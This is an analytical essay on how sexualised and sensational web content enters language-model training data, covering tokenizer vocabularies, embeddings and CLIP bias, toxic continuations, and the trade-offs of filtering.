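When they sorted pictures by score, the content changed gradually from clearly safe to explicit, with no obvious place for a cutoff. They set the threshold for their own detector by hand and used the recommended threshold for the other. Near the thresholds, they found pictures that were only mildly unsafe or even safe, and for one detector, much of the nudity in this range was in sculptures and paintings.

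The third detector gives only a yes or no, but its developers also had to choose a boundary, which the output doesn't show. Many of the pictures it rejected weren't clearly unsafe. Aubin and colleagues removed every picture that any of the three detectors flagged, accepting that they would lose some harmless ones. The rule cut 1.19 million pictures from a pool of about 120 million.

The same trade-off applies to text. Suppose a filter estimates that a page is harmful with probability *p*. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a harmful page and *L* the cost of losing a harmless one. Keeping the page costs *pK* on average and dropping it costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so it is better to drop the page if

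*p* > *L* / (*K* + *L*).

If keeping a harmful page is as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold for removing a page is a 0.5 probability that it is harmful. If keeping a harmful page is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. A company that builds a tutor for children and one that builds a tool for crime novelists could reasonably choose very different thresholds for the same classifier.

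The formula also assumes that each page is either harmful or not. If one reader in three finds a profile leering, *p* = 1/3 may just be the share of readers who see it that way. Choosing a threshold then means choosing whose judgement counts, even with a more accurate classifier.

### The case for keeping it

Most lurid journalism and racy writing is lawful, and there is a reasonable argument that developers shouldn't treat it as a defect. Gruesome detail can be the point of a report, for example when police have called a beating a minor scuffle. Novels contain murders and sex scenes because adults want to read about them. Frank writing about sex also helps people who can't easily ask anyone they know. Filters also have a record of removing harmless text about minorities. Even Mendu and colleagues, whose aim is safer training data, would keep artistic nudity and lessons about consent.

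This argument is convincing for court reports, fiction and sex education, but much weaker for a strip of sexual teasers, which tells the reader almost nothing, and for an advertisement that sells women by nationality. It is also weaker for the nightdress headline, because the murdered woman had no say in how the newspaper described her.

Developers don't have to include a page in a training corpus just because it is lawful. FineWeb-Edu leaves out 92% of FineWeb because those pages had too little educational value. Nearly all of them were presumably lawful, and few people would call leaving them out censorship. A developer could likewise drop the nightdress story for the way it treats the victim.

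## How does this material enter tokens and embeddings?

A phrase that spam pages repeat often enough can become a single token in a model's vocabulary. During training, every token also gets an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the words it tends to appear with, including sexual ones. Programs that turn whole pages or pictures into embeddings learn similar associations, and developers use some of these programs to filter the next corpus.

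### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A model needs a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. The method starts with single bytes, which in English are single letters. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

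Suppose the text contains only the words "tea" (six times), "team" (four times) and "eat" (three times).

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 13 | ea |
| 2 | t + ea | 10 | tea |
| 3 | tea + m | 4 | team |

After three merges, "team" is a single token, while "eat" still takes two ("ea" and "t").

The tokenizer counts occurrences, not pages or websites. A greeting that appears once on each of 1,000 pages has 1,000 occurrences, while a spam slogan that appears 50 times on each of 200 pages has 10,000, so the slogan will probably become a token sooner. Harmless text can also become tokens through repetition. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined the tokens that StarCoder2, a model for writing code, had barely learned to use, and found that 44% were variable names or parts of them. It argues that developers could prevent such tokens by reducing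 overfitting to large code repositories.

Merges usually stop at spaces, so an English phrase remains several tokens however often it appears. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole slogan can become one token. This makes spam much easier to spot in a Chinese vocabulary than in an English one. A racy English headline about an actress's beach photos is made up of ordinary tokens such as "beach" and "photos", so it can't be detected from the vocabulary.

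### Pornography and gambling in GPT-4o's vocabulary

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, MIT Technology Review reported on a list of 100 of the model's Chinese tokens. Only three were common enough to be used in everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling or pornography.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had a team of 12 native speakers label the Chinese tokens in this vocabulary. The team searched Google for tokens they couldn't judge directly, because some look harmless, such as one that literally means "green grass" but refers to pornographic software. The table covers tokens of at least three Chinese characters.

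| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Online games | 14 | 0.8% |
| All five | 773 | 46.6% |

Pornography and gambling together account for 678 tokens, or 41% of the roughly 1,660 implied by the percentages in the table. The figure of "more than 23%" in the paper's abstract probably comes from a larger set in an appendix, where 912 of 3,920 labelled tokens (23.3%) fall into one of the five categories. That set seems to include two-character tokens, which are more often ordinary words.

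The team trained a model to look for such tokens in other vocabularies and found far fewer, with 48 in Qwen's and 17 in DeepSeek's. Some of the tokens it flagged are false alarms. The four "adult" tokens in the vocabulary of GLM-4, a Chinese model, mean "sex life", "sexual disease", "sexual problem" and "yellow", which is also slang for pornographic.

A vocabulary is hard to change once a model has trained with it. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) points out that a vocabulary's flaws carry through training and deployment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI reused this vocabulary in later models, including GPT-5.

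### Estimating the share of the training data

Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs first, so a token's number in the vocabulary gives a rough idea of how common it was. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open corpora and fitted the relationship

*F*(*i*) = *a* × *i*^*b*,

where *F*(*i*) is the frequency of token number *i*, and *b* is negative because later tokens are rarer. They tested the method on the Chinese part of mC4, a multilingual version of C4. It estimated that 3.13% of the text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%.

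They then applied the formula to token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese pornographic performer, and estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They divided this figure by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention it to estimate that such pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

This step multiplies a tiny number by about 5,900 (0.5 / 0.000085). If the pages OpenAI collected mentioned the name twice as densely as those in the researchers' sample, the estimate would fall by half.

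As a check, the team mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its real position. But this was 0.5% of all the text, most of which is English, whereas the formula gives a share of only the Chinese text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates from the order of merges that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. Even if all of that were Chinese, 0.5% of it would be only about 0.2% of the total.

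The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello", which seems to be a mistake. The two tokens are close together in the vocabulary, at positions 185,946 and 188,633, which implies nearly equal frequencies. But the formula for shares multiplies each token's frequency by its length, and this alone gives a ratio of 2.5 because the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

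The vocabulary is therefore good evidence that the data contained a lot of Chinese spam, but the 0.5% is a rough guess.

### Measuring Chinese corpora directly

Researchers can avoid this guesswork with open corpora. For *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained new tokenizers on samples of 11 Chinese corpora and six years of Common Crawl, then classified the tokens and counted how often each occurred. In the raw crawl, adult content made up 24.7% of the tokens counted in 2021, 28.0% in 2024 and 68.7% in 2026.

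These figures cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters, which leaves out most everyday words, so they don't mean that two-thirds of Chinese web text is pornographic. By this measure 25.4% of mC4 is polluted, compared with the 2.14% in the earlier study.

Filtering removes most of this material. The adult share was at most 0.16% in the five cleanest corpora, which come from trusted sources or were quality-filtered, but 76.1% in OSCAR, which its developers leave fairly raw. A fixed word list would soon stop working because adult sites keep changing their vocabulary. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus.

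Spam also gets into training data through respectable pages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a news page in mC4 that was mostly normal text but had spam at the top and bottom, including a gambling phrase that appeared 67 times. This page is a more extreme version of the crime story with sexual teasers below it.

### What a token proves about the model

A token for a pornographic phrase shows that the phrase was frequent in the tokenizer's training data, but the model itself may have learned from different text. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2's tokenizer on WebText and reused it for GPT-3, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). Qwen's developers started from an OpenAI vocabulary and added Chinese words.

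Developers can also clean the data after building the tokenizer. In its documentation for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, OpenAI says it extended GPT-4o's tokenizer and filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially on biosecurity. The vocabulary still contains the spam phrases, whether or not the filter removed the pages they came from.

GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that these tokens appeared in its training data less often than their place in the vocabulary implies. When asked to repeat a polluted token, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 96% for ordinary ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which doesn't have these tokens and builds the phrases from smaller ones, repeated every phrase. Another explanation, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is that the tokens appeared in GPT-4o's pretraining but not in later training. The model's tendency to respond to one spam token with others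 supports this, because it could hardly do so if the tokens had never appeared together in its training data.

Evidence from gpt-oss's weights is also mixed. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, scored how strongly each token takes part in the main patterns of the model's output matrix, which holds one list of numbers per token. The average score was 9.95. A cluster of Chinese gambling phrases scored about 0.87, close to the 0.63 of reserved tokens that stand for no text, so the model probably barely trained on those phrases. But a blog post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, argues from the same model's weights that GPT-5 did train on phrases from adult websites. One commenter objected that many factors affect the size of a token's embedding, so further experiments are needed to settle the matter. The paper and the post could both be right, since the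 models may have trained more on the adult phrases than on the gambling phrases.

The absence of such tokens proves little either. The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has none, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues say may indicate clean data. But *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was computer code, which may have left little room for long Chinese phrases of any kind.

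### How neighbouring words shape a vector

Most sexualised content in English consists of ordinary tokens, so its influence has to show up in the numbers attached to them. A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)) ].

Here *p*(*w*) and *p*(*c*) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share that contain both. If the words appear together as often as they would by chance, PMI is 0. With base-2 logarithms, each additional point doubles how often they appear together relative to chance.

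Take an invented corpus of a million short passages, of which 20,000 contain sexual words. It mentions two ethnic groups.

| | Passages naming the group | Also containing sexual words | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Group B | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Group A's name appears in sexual passages five times as often as its overall frequency would predict, so it is associated with sex. Group B's name is not, even though it appears in twice as many sexual passages as Group A's.

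If a filter removes 80% of the sexual passages, regardless of whom they describe, 20 of Group A's remain, against 3.7 expected by chance, and its PMI is 2.4. The association is no weaker than before filtering. To weaken it, the filter would have to remove sexual text about Group A at a higher rate than other sexual text. That is difficult if much of the sexual text about Group A is politely worded fetishising language, which filters tend to miss.

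Older word-embedding methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so researchers can train embeddings on a set of texts and see which words end up close together. *Reflecting the Male Gaze* (2024) uses this to test whether words for women in novels are closer than words for men to about 1,000 words related to appearance. Words for women should be closer if a novel presents women mainly as something to look at.

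### Why next-token training has a similar effect

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, never calculates PMI, but it has to learn much the same thing to predict text well. The formula above can be rearranged as

*p*(*w* | *c*) = *p*(*w*) × 2^PMI(*w*, *c*),

where *p*(*w* | *c*) is the probability of *w* in a passage that contains *c*. Sexual words appear in 2% of all passages but in 10% of those that name Group A (2% × 5). A model that ignored the group's name would predict these passages badly.

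The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. Each token *v* in the vocabulary has its own output vector, *u*ᵥ, and the model calculates

*p*(*v*) = exp(*h* · *u*ᵥ) / Σ exp(*h* · *u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. If the next word in the corpus is a sexual one, training moves that word's vector towards *h* and the other vectors away from it. It also adjusts the rest of the network so that similar text produces an *h* closer to that word. After many such passages, the group's name alone makes sexual words somewhat more likely.

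PMI is an average over all contexts, however, while the model uses the whole of the context it is given. The association may have almost no effect in an article about a hospital but a strong effect after the opening line of a dating advertisement. Even after filtering makes sexual passages rare, the model may still learn that they are more likely to involve one group than another.

Miyashita used singular value decomposition to look for such patterns in the output matrices of three open models. This method finds the main directions in a matrix and lists the tokens that point most strongly along each one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lists for several directions included words that Miyashita considered ethically unsuitable for publication. The pattern appeared in both the base model and the version trained as an assistant, so the later training hadn't removed it. The lists for gpt-oss and Gemma 2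 contained no such words.

The paper doesn't list the words or say whether they are sexual. The tokens in these groups also had rather dissimilar vectors and came from unrelated subjects. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the model has a distinct internal representation of sexual content.

### Sexual objectification in CLIP

The best evidence on embeddings of whole items is a few years old and concerns images. CLIP trains on pictures and their captions, moving the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If captions on the web sexualise women, the embeddings of pictures of women will take on that association.

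*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one open imitation. It cites earlier research in which word embeddings from internet text linked women with sexual content and appearance, and men with engineering and sport.

Their tests compare two sets of pictures, *X* and *Y*, with two sets of descriptions, *A* and *B*. For a picture *w*, the association *s*(*w*) is its average similarity to *A* minus its average similarity to *B*. The effect size is

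*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the pictures.

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

One experiment used pictures from a psychology database. They showed ten women from the waist up, once in a black shirt and once in only a bra, with the same facial expressions. The descriptions were phrases such as "angry person" and the same phrases without the emotion. A positive *d* means the models linked the emotion more with the pictures with the shirt.

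Another experiment used ordinary photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 women and 20 men in each group. The descriptions were either job titles or phrases that present someone as a sexual partner. Here, a positive *d* means the women's pictures were more strongly associated with the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, than the men's were.

| Test | Models with a significant effect | Largest *d* |
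|---|---|---|
| Anger (clearly shown) | 7 of 9 | 1.37 |
| Sadness (clearly shown) | 5 of 9 | 1.61 |
| Happiness (clearly shown) | 2 of 9 | 1.26 |
| Business | 8 of 9 | 1.20 |
| Medicine | 7 of 9 | 1.11 |
| Science | 3 of 9 | 0.65 |

One more model had a significant effect in the opposite direction for happiness. It had no significant effect for anger or sadness, so the bias isn't uniform across versions of CLIP.

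The results on professions are more convincing evidence of bias against women because they compare women with men. The emotion results could partly reflect how CLIP represents bare skin on anyone, since psychologists had no matching database of partly clothed men. A woman's picture could also lean further towards the sexual phrases than a man's does and still be much closer to "manager" than to any of those phrases, so *d* does not show that CLIP would classify a picture of an executive as one of a sexual partner.

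Two other papers found signs of sexual content in CLIP's representations. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) shows one unit in a CLIP model whose best-matching texts are nearly all sexual. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), researchers generated pictures to match CLIP's representation of a successful female university student, and many of the pictures showed underwear or partial nudity.

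Two newer studies, both of images and captions, look more closely at where such biases come from. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that a model's pretraining data predicts its bias, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) audits the image collection behind the open model that Wolfe and colleagues tested. There seems to be no comparable test from 2025 or 2026 of sexual objectification in the text embedding models that developers use to filter web pages.

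### Embeddings inside the filters

That gap matters because FineWeb-Edu's classifier calculates its score from a text embedding. An embedding model trained on web text therefore helps determine which web text later models are trained on, and those models may include new embedding models.

Suppose one number in the embedding mostly reflects sexual content, and the classifier gives it a weight of −2. A harmless page about Group A's history gets 0.15 on this number, because the group's name often appears near sexual words. A similar page about Group B gets 0.05. The page about Group A therefore scores 0.2 points lower (2 × 0.10). If the page about Group B scores 2.6, the page about Group A scores 2.4 and falls below the cutoff of about 2.5.

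Removing such pages could strengthen the association that led the filter to remove them. If the filter removed half of the 900 harmless passages about Group A in the invented corpus and none of the 100 sexual ones, the sexual share would rise from 10% to 18%, and PMI from 2.3 to 3.2. A real educational filter would also remove most of the explicit passages, so the association could just as well weaken.

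Nobody seems to have measured, for text, whether bias grows when a new embedding model is trained on filtered data and then used for the next round of filtering. The closest evidence is *Who's in and who's out?*, which measured one round of CLIP filtering on images and captions. The filter removed data related to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates, and often made existing imbalances worse. The study didn't train a new embedding model on the remaining data, so it can't show whether the bias grows.

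In an experiment on text, researchers could train two embedding models on the same corpus, one with its sexualised content and one without. They would build the same quality classifier on each model, filter the same pages with both classifiers, and compare which pages about each group the classifiers keep. They could then repeat the process with new embedding models trained on the two selections.

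## How does it affect the text that models generate?

When a prompt contains lurid or sexual text, base models usually continue it, and they occasionally write such text with no prompt. Cleaner training data seems to reduce the unprompted text more than the continuations. It is much less clear whether training on sensational text also makes models worse at unrelated tasks.

### Continuing a lurid prompt

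If a base model's prompt is a headline that promises "horrifying" details of a murder, the most likely continuation is a lurid account, because that is what usually follows such headlines on web pages. A model that produces one may therefore just be predicting the text accurately.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, cut each in half, and gave the first half to five models of the time. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which were scored for toxicity with Perspective. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones.

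A prompt counts toward the 50% if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic, so the figure makes the model seem more toxic than it is. If all the harmless prompts were equally risky, a model would reach 50% with only 2.7% of its continuations being toxic (1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50). Prompts differ in risk, so the real average must be somewhat higher.

More than a third of the harmless prompts must also have been the openings of sentences that turned toxic later. Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences so that half were toxic as a whole, but only 22% of the first halves, which served as the prompts, were toxic. Some of the riskiest harmless prompts ended with an opening quotation mark or half of a stock phrase.

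*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model, used the same prompts and found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. The paper suggests that large models are sometimes too strongly influenced by the prompt.

### A newer test with web passages

Mendu and colleagues built a test called HAVOC, which covers all five of their kinds of harm. They used a language model to extract 10,376 passages from web pages and choose where to cut each one to maximise the risk of a toxic continuation. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families then continued each opening part, or prefix, for up to 200 tokens. The models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

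The table shows how often the result was toxic, averaged over the six models.

| Prefix | Any harm | Sexual | Hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Topical | 12.3% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Toxic | 76.2% | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| All | 26.8% | 8.0% | 3.7% |

(The paper defines the second row as safe and topical prefixes together. That can't be right for the single harms, because the overall sexual rate of 8.0% would then have to lie between 10.7% and 79.9%. The row probably covers topical prefixes only.)

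Toxic sexual prefixes led to toxic continuations most often, about 80% of the time. Models seldom produced toxic sexual text from a safe prefix, but they did so from about one topical prefix in nine. A prompt about sexual health is therefore riskier than one about gardening, even though neither is harmful.

The 76% overstates how much toxic text the models wrote. Mendu and colleagues labelled the prefix and continuation together, so a toxic prefix could make the whole text count as toxic even if the model added something bland. They also did the labelling with their own prompt, TTP, which counts misinformation as toxic. In one of their examples, the "toxic" continuation of a passage about microwave ovens only claims that the manufacturers don't want to study the harm their products do.

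The overall 27% depends on the choice of prefixes. Judging by the figures, about a quarter of the prefixes were toxic, compared with about 4% of FineWeb pages. If the prefixes had matched FineWeb's mix of safe, topical and toxic pages, the same rates for each category would have given about 12% overall. Even that is probably too high for ordinary text, because the prefixes were cut in a way meant to provoke the models.

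HAVOC can't show whether cleaner data would help. The rates were similar across the six models, but none of them had an otherwise identical version trained on filtered pages. Mendu and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

### Writing it with no prompt

Gehman and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a very small model, GPT-2. They had it write texts from only a marker for the start of a document. They then trained one copy further on non-toxic documents from OpenWebText and another on toxic ones, and repeated the test.

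| Version of GPT-2 | At least one toxic text in 25 | Implied rate per text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 1.6% |
| More training on non-toxic text | 9% | 0.4% |
| More training on toxic text | 93% | 10% |

The last column solves 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵ for *p*, which is reasonable here because every text starts from the same point.

This is good evidence that training text affects what a model writes unprompted, because the model and the test stayed the same and only the extra documents differed. However, the cleaner copy still wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for 59% of toxic prompts, compared with 88% for the original.

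CTRL, another old model, showed a similar pattern. Users could set it to write like Wikipedia, and in that mode its unprompted text was much less toxic than its usual output. But it still produced toxic text at least once for 44% of harmless prompts, compared with 50% in its ordinary web mode.

When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on the blocklist used to filter C4, the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%.

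### Quality filters did not make models less toxic

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of quality filtering by training 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a different selection from C4. They gave the models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and others about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with Perspective.

| Training data | Share of C4 kept | Change in toxic generation |
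|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality pages removed, mildest filter | 91% | +7.3% |
| Stricter | 84% | +10.4% |
| Stricter still | 73% | +11.1% |
| Strictest | 46% | +9.6% |
| Highest-quality pages removed | 73% | +9.7% |

Removing high-quality pages raised the toxicity score almost as much as removing low-quality pages did. If high-quality pages made models more toxic, the score should have fallen. Longpre and colleagues also conclude that the quality score can't explain the increase by itself. This fits their finding that pages rated high and low in quality contained similar amounts of profanity and sexual text.

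The increase may also be smaller than it looks. The score appears to average the percentage changes on three tests, and most of the increase comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion. On those prompts, the unfiltered model scored 3.4 and the filtered ones scored 3.8 to 4.3, with margins of about 0.7 either way. Another table in the paper gives 3.9 for an unfiltered C4 model. With that table's baseline, the increases shrink to between 3% and 6%.

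A small rise could still be real, because all five filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one on the harmless prompts (44.0 to 46.0, against 41.8). But Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much scores vary between identical runs. The safer conclusion is that this kind of filter didn't reduce toxic generation.

### Books and Reddit links

The same team also removed one source at a time from the Pile.

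| Source removed | Share of the data | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| OpenWebText | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

Removing books from the training data reduced toxic generation about three times as much as removing Common Crawl, although Common Crawl is roughly four times as large as the books portion. This is consistent with books being the most profane and sexual part of the Pile. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al.) reports a similar result for GPT-1, which was trained only on books and wrote more toxic text unprompted than the newer models did.

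The result for OpenWebText is harder to interpret because many of the test prompts came from an earlier version of the same collection. A model trained on OpenWebText may have seen some of the test sentences and remembered how they ended. Removing OpenWebText would then improve the score without making the model milder on other text.

Neither result means developers should drop novels. A good crime novel may need language that Perspective flags, and Perspective can't distinguish a sex scene that suits its story from a leering description in a news report.

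### Does sensational text damage other abilities?

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether junk text makes models worse at reasoning and other tasks. They used posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways.

The first definition uses only a post's length and engagement. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. Its prompt listed conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and sensationalised headlines as junk, along with spam, very brief posts and boasting about holidays. The control posts were those it classed as factual and thoughtful. Human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

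The second definition is the relevant one for lurid web pages, although it covers much more than sensationalism. Xing and colleagues took four models already trained as assistants and trained each further on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or control posts. They then briefly trained every model on the same instruction examples so that it could answer test questions properly.

The table shows results for the second definition. In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions step by step, and in the long-text test, it must find and combine details in a long passage.

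| Model | Reasoning: control | Reasoning: junk | Long text: control | Long text: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 67.7 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 41.3 | 41.0 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.4 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 |

Llama 3 got clearly worse, but Qwen 3, the newest of the four models, hardly changed. Short, popular posts did more damage. Under the first definition, Llama 3's score fell from 72.1 to 57.2 on reasoning and from 89.7 to 71.0 on long text. Most of its reasoning errors came from giving an answer without working through the problem first.

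One obvious objection is that any extra training on a narrow set of posts might harm a finished model. Xing and colleagues checked this by training Llama 3 on the same number of tokens from C4. They compared the result only with the short, popular posts, which did much more harm. But a comparison with the sensational posts is just as informative:

| Llama 3 8B after more training on | Reasoning | Long text |
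|---|---|---|
| Sensational and other junk posts | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary C4 pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| No extra posts or pages | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Ordinary web pages harmed reasoning at least as much as the sensational posts did. The posts did more harm than the web pages only on the long-text test, and that could be partly because the posts are short.

When the training steps were a tenth as large, the damage from short, popular posts mostly disappeared, though the model also learned less from them.

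### How far this applies to web pages

The experiment provides little evidence about how a few per cent of lurid pages in a corpus like FineWeb would affect a model. When 80% of the posts were junk and 20% were good, Llama 3 scored 77.6 on reasoning and 92.9 on long text, close to the control. By comparison, only about 3.5% of FineWeb pages report on or discuss hate and violence, and many of those are sober.

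Unlike a typical post, a web page such as a lurid court report may run to a thousand words and keep track of a dozen people and events, so it gives the model practice with long texts. Ordinary pretraining also mixes such reports with trillions of other tokens instead of concentrating them at the end.

Xing and colleagues accept most of these limits. They say that their work studies continued training on one platform and can't isolate particular kinds of content, such as misinformation. The study would be more relevant to a company that updates a finished model every week with a feed of viral stories.

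### What assistant training hides

Most people use models that have had assistant training, which teaches them to answer requests helpfully and to refuse some. Longpre and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of training reduced toxic output. An assistant given the nightdress headline might summarise or comment on it, whereas a base model would probably write the rest of the article.

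Assistant training doesn't erase what the model learned from the article, though. Miyashita's groups of unsuitable words, for instance, remained in a Qwen model after assistant training. The training changes which text is likely in a conversation, but the model can still produce other styles when the context calls for them, as it must when a user asks for a parody of a tabloid.

Further training can weaken the restraint even if the new text is respectable. Xing and colleagues measured how far Llama 3 complied with harmful instructions, on a scale where higher scores are worse. It scored 61.4 without the posts, 83.8 after training on the factual and thoughtful ones, and 84.4 after the sensational ones. The two kinds of post were almost equally bad on this test, so most of the loss came from the extra training itself. (The test covers dangerous requests, and a model that fails it won't necessarily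 write lurid prose.)

The damage was hard to repair. After training Llama 3 on the short, popular posts, the team trained it on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. The model still did about 17 points worse than the baseline on both reasoning and harmful compliance. A developer's own safety training might well do better than these general-purpose examples.

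### Sexualised descriptions in ordinary stories

None of these experiments measures the milder problem of models describing women by their looks without being asked to. Perspective would mostly fail to detect it, and HAVOC reports racy descriptions together with pornography.

Assistant training may also reduce objectification less than it reduces pornography. It discourages replies that human raters mark as bad or that break written rules, but people often disagree about where objectification starts. If raters don't notice a leering sentence in an otherwise good story, training won't discourage it and may even reward the story that contains it.

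Researchers could test a model directly by asking it for a thousand short profiles of athletes, changing only the sex or nationality in the request, and counting the sentences about appearance. If, for example, 12% of the sentences about women and 4% of those about men were about looks, that would show a bias in the model, but not where the bias came from.

To trace the bias to the corpus, researchers would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included sexualised pages. They should test both models before and after assistant training, because that training could remove the bias or introduce a new one.

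### Rewriting web pages into new training text

Sexualised material can also reach a model through synthetic text, which is text written by another model. Developers commonly have one model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style, then train another on the result.

Such a rewrite would probably remove some of the sensationalism, including the capitals, exclamation marks and strip of teaser links. But the murdered nurse's hair colour, age and nightdress are information, so a faithful rewrite would keep them. The new version could say in sober prose that the victim, a blonde nurse of 24, was alone in her nightdress. The choice of facts would still be odd, but the page would have lost most of the signs that a clickbait detector could use.

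A rewritten page may also pass a filter that the original failed. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia, 6% of the pages went from failing to passing. Lurid pages may well gain less from rewriting than the average page because of their subject.

The amount of sensational or sexualised material in a synthetic corpus depends on how much each rewrite removes and how many versions of each page the developer makes. Suppose each rewrite keeps 30% of the sexualised sentences, and the developer makes five versions of every page, each as long as the original. The synthetic corpus then contains 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 times as many sexualised sentences as the original pages, but their share of the text is only 30% of what it was, because the corpus is five times as large.

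The rewriting model can add material of its own as well. If *s* is the sexualised share of the text before a rewrite, *r* the fraction that survives and *a* the share that the model adds, the new share is

*s*′ = *rs* + *a*.

With *s* = 0.9%, *r* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1%, the share falls to 0.37% after one round and 0.21% after two. It never falls below *a* / (1 − *r*), which is 0.14% here. After several rounds, the original pages have little effect on the share, which depends mostly on how the model rewrites text.

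These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of *r* or *a* for sexualised or sensational text. HAVOC doesn't provide one, because its models continued deliberately provocative passages instead of rewriting text. Researchers could estimate both by having people mark the sexualised sentences in a few thousand pairs of original and rewritten pages. They would need to check whether each marked sentence in the rewrite has a counterpart in the original, because comparing totals can't separate what the model kept from what it added.

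## What would stricter or different filtering change, and what would it cost?

Stricter toxicity filtering makes models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and slightly worse at answering questions. It also removes some groups of people from the data more than others. Developers can avoid some of these problems by deleting single lines, rewriting pages or labelling them, although most tests of these methods used insults and dangerous requests, not sensational news or sexualised profiles.

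### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of filtering's drawbacks in 2023. They filtered C4 with Perspective at five thresholds, trained a model on each version, and tested the models on about 30 sets of questions.

| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
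| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing the most extreme 2% of the data caused no measurable loss. Stricter thresholds did cause losses, and they probably removed a lot of harmless text. A threshold of 0.5 removes 24% of C4, whereas Mendu and colleagues classed only about 4% of raw Common Crawl pages as toxic. Even if those pages were 2.5 times as long as average, like the highly toxic documents in C4, they would make up only about 10% of the text.

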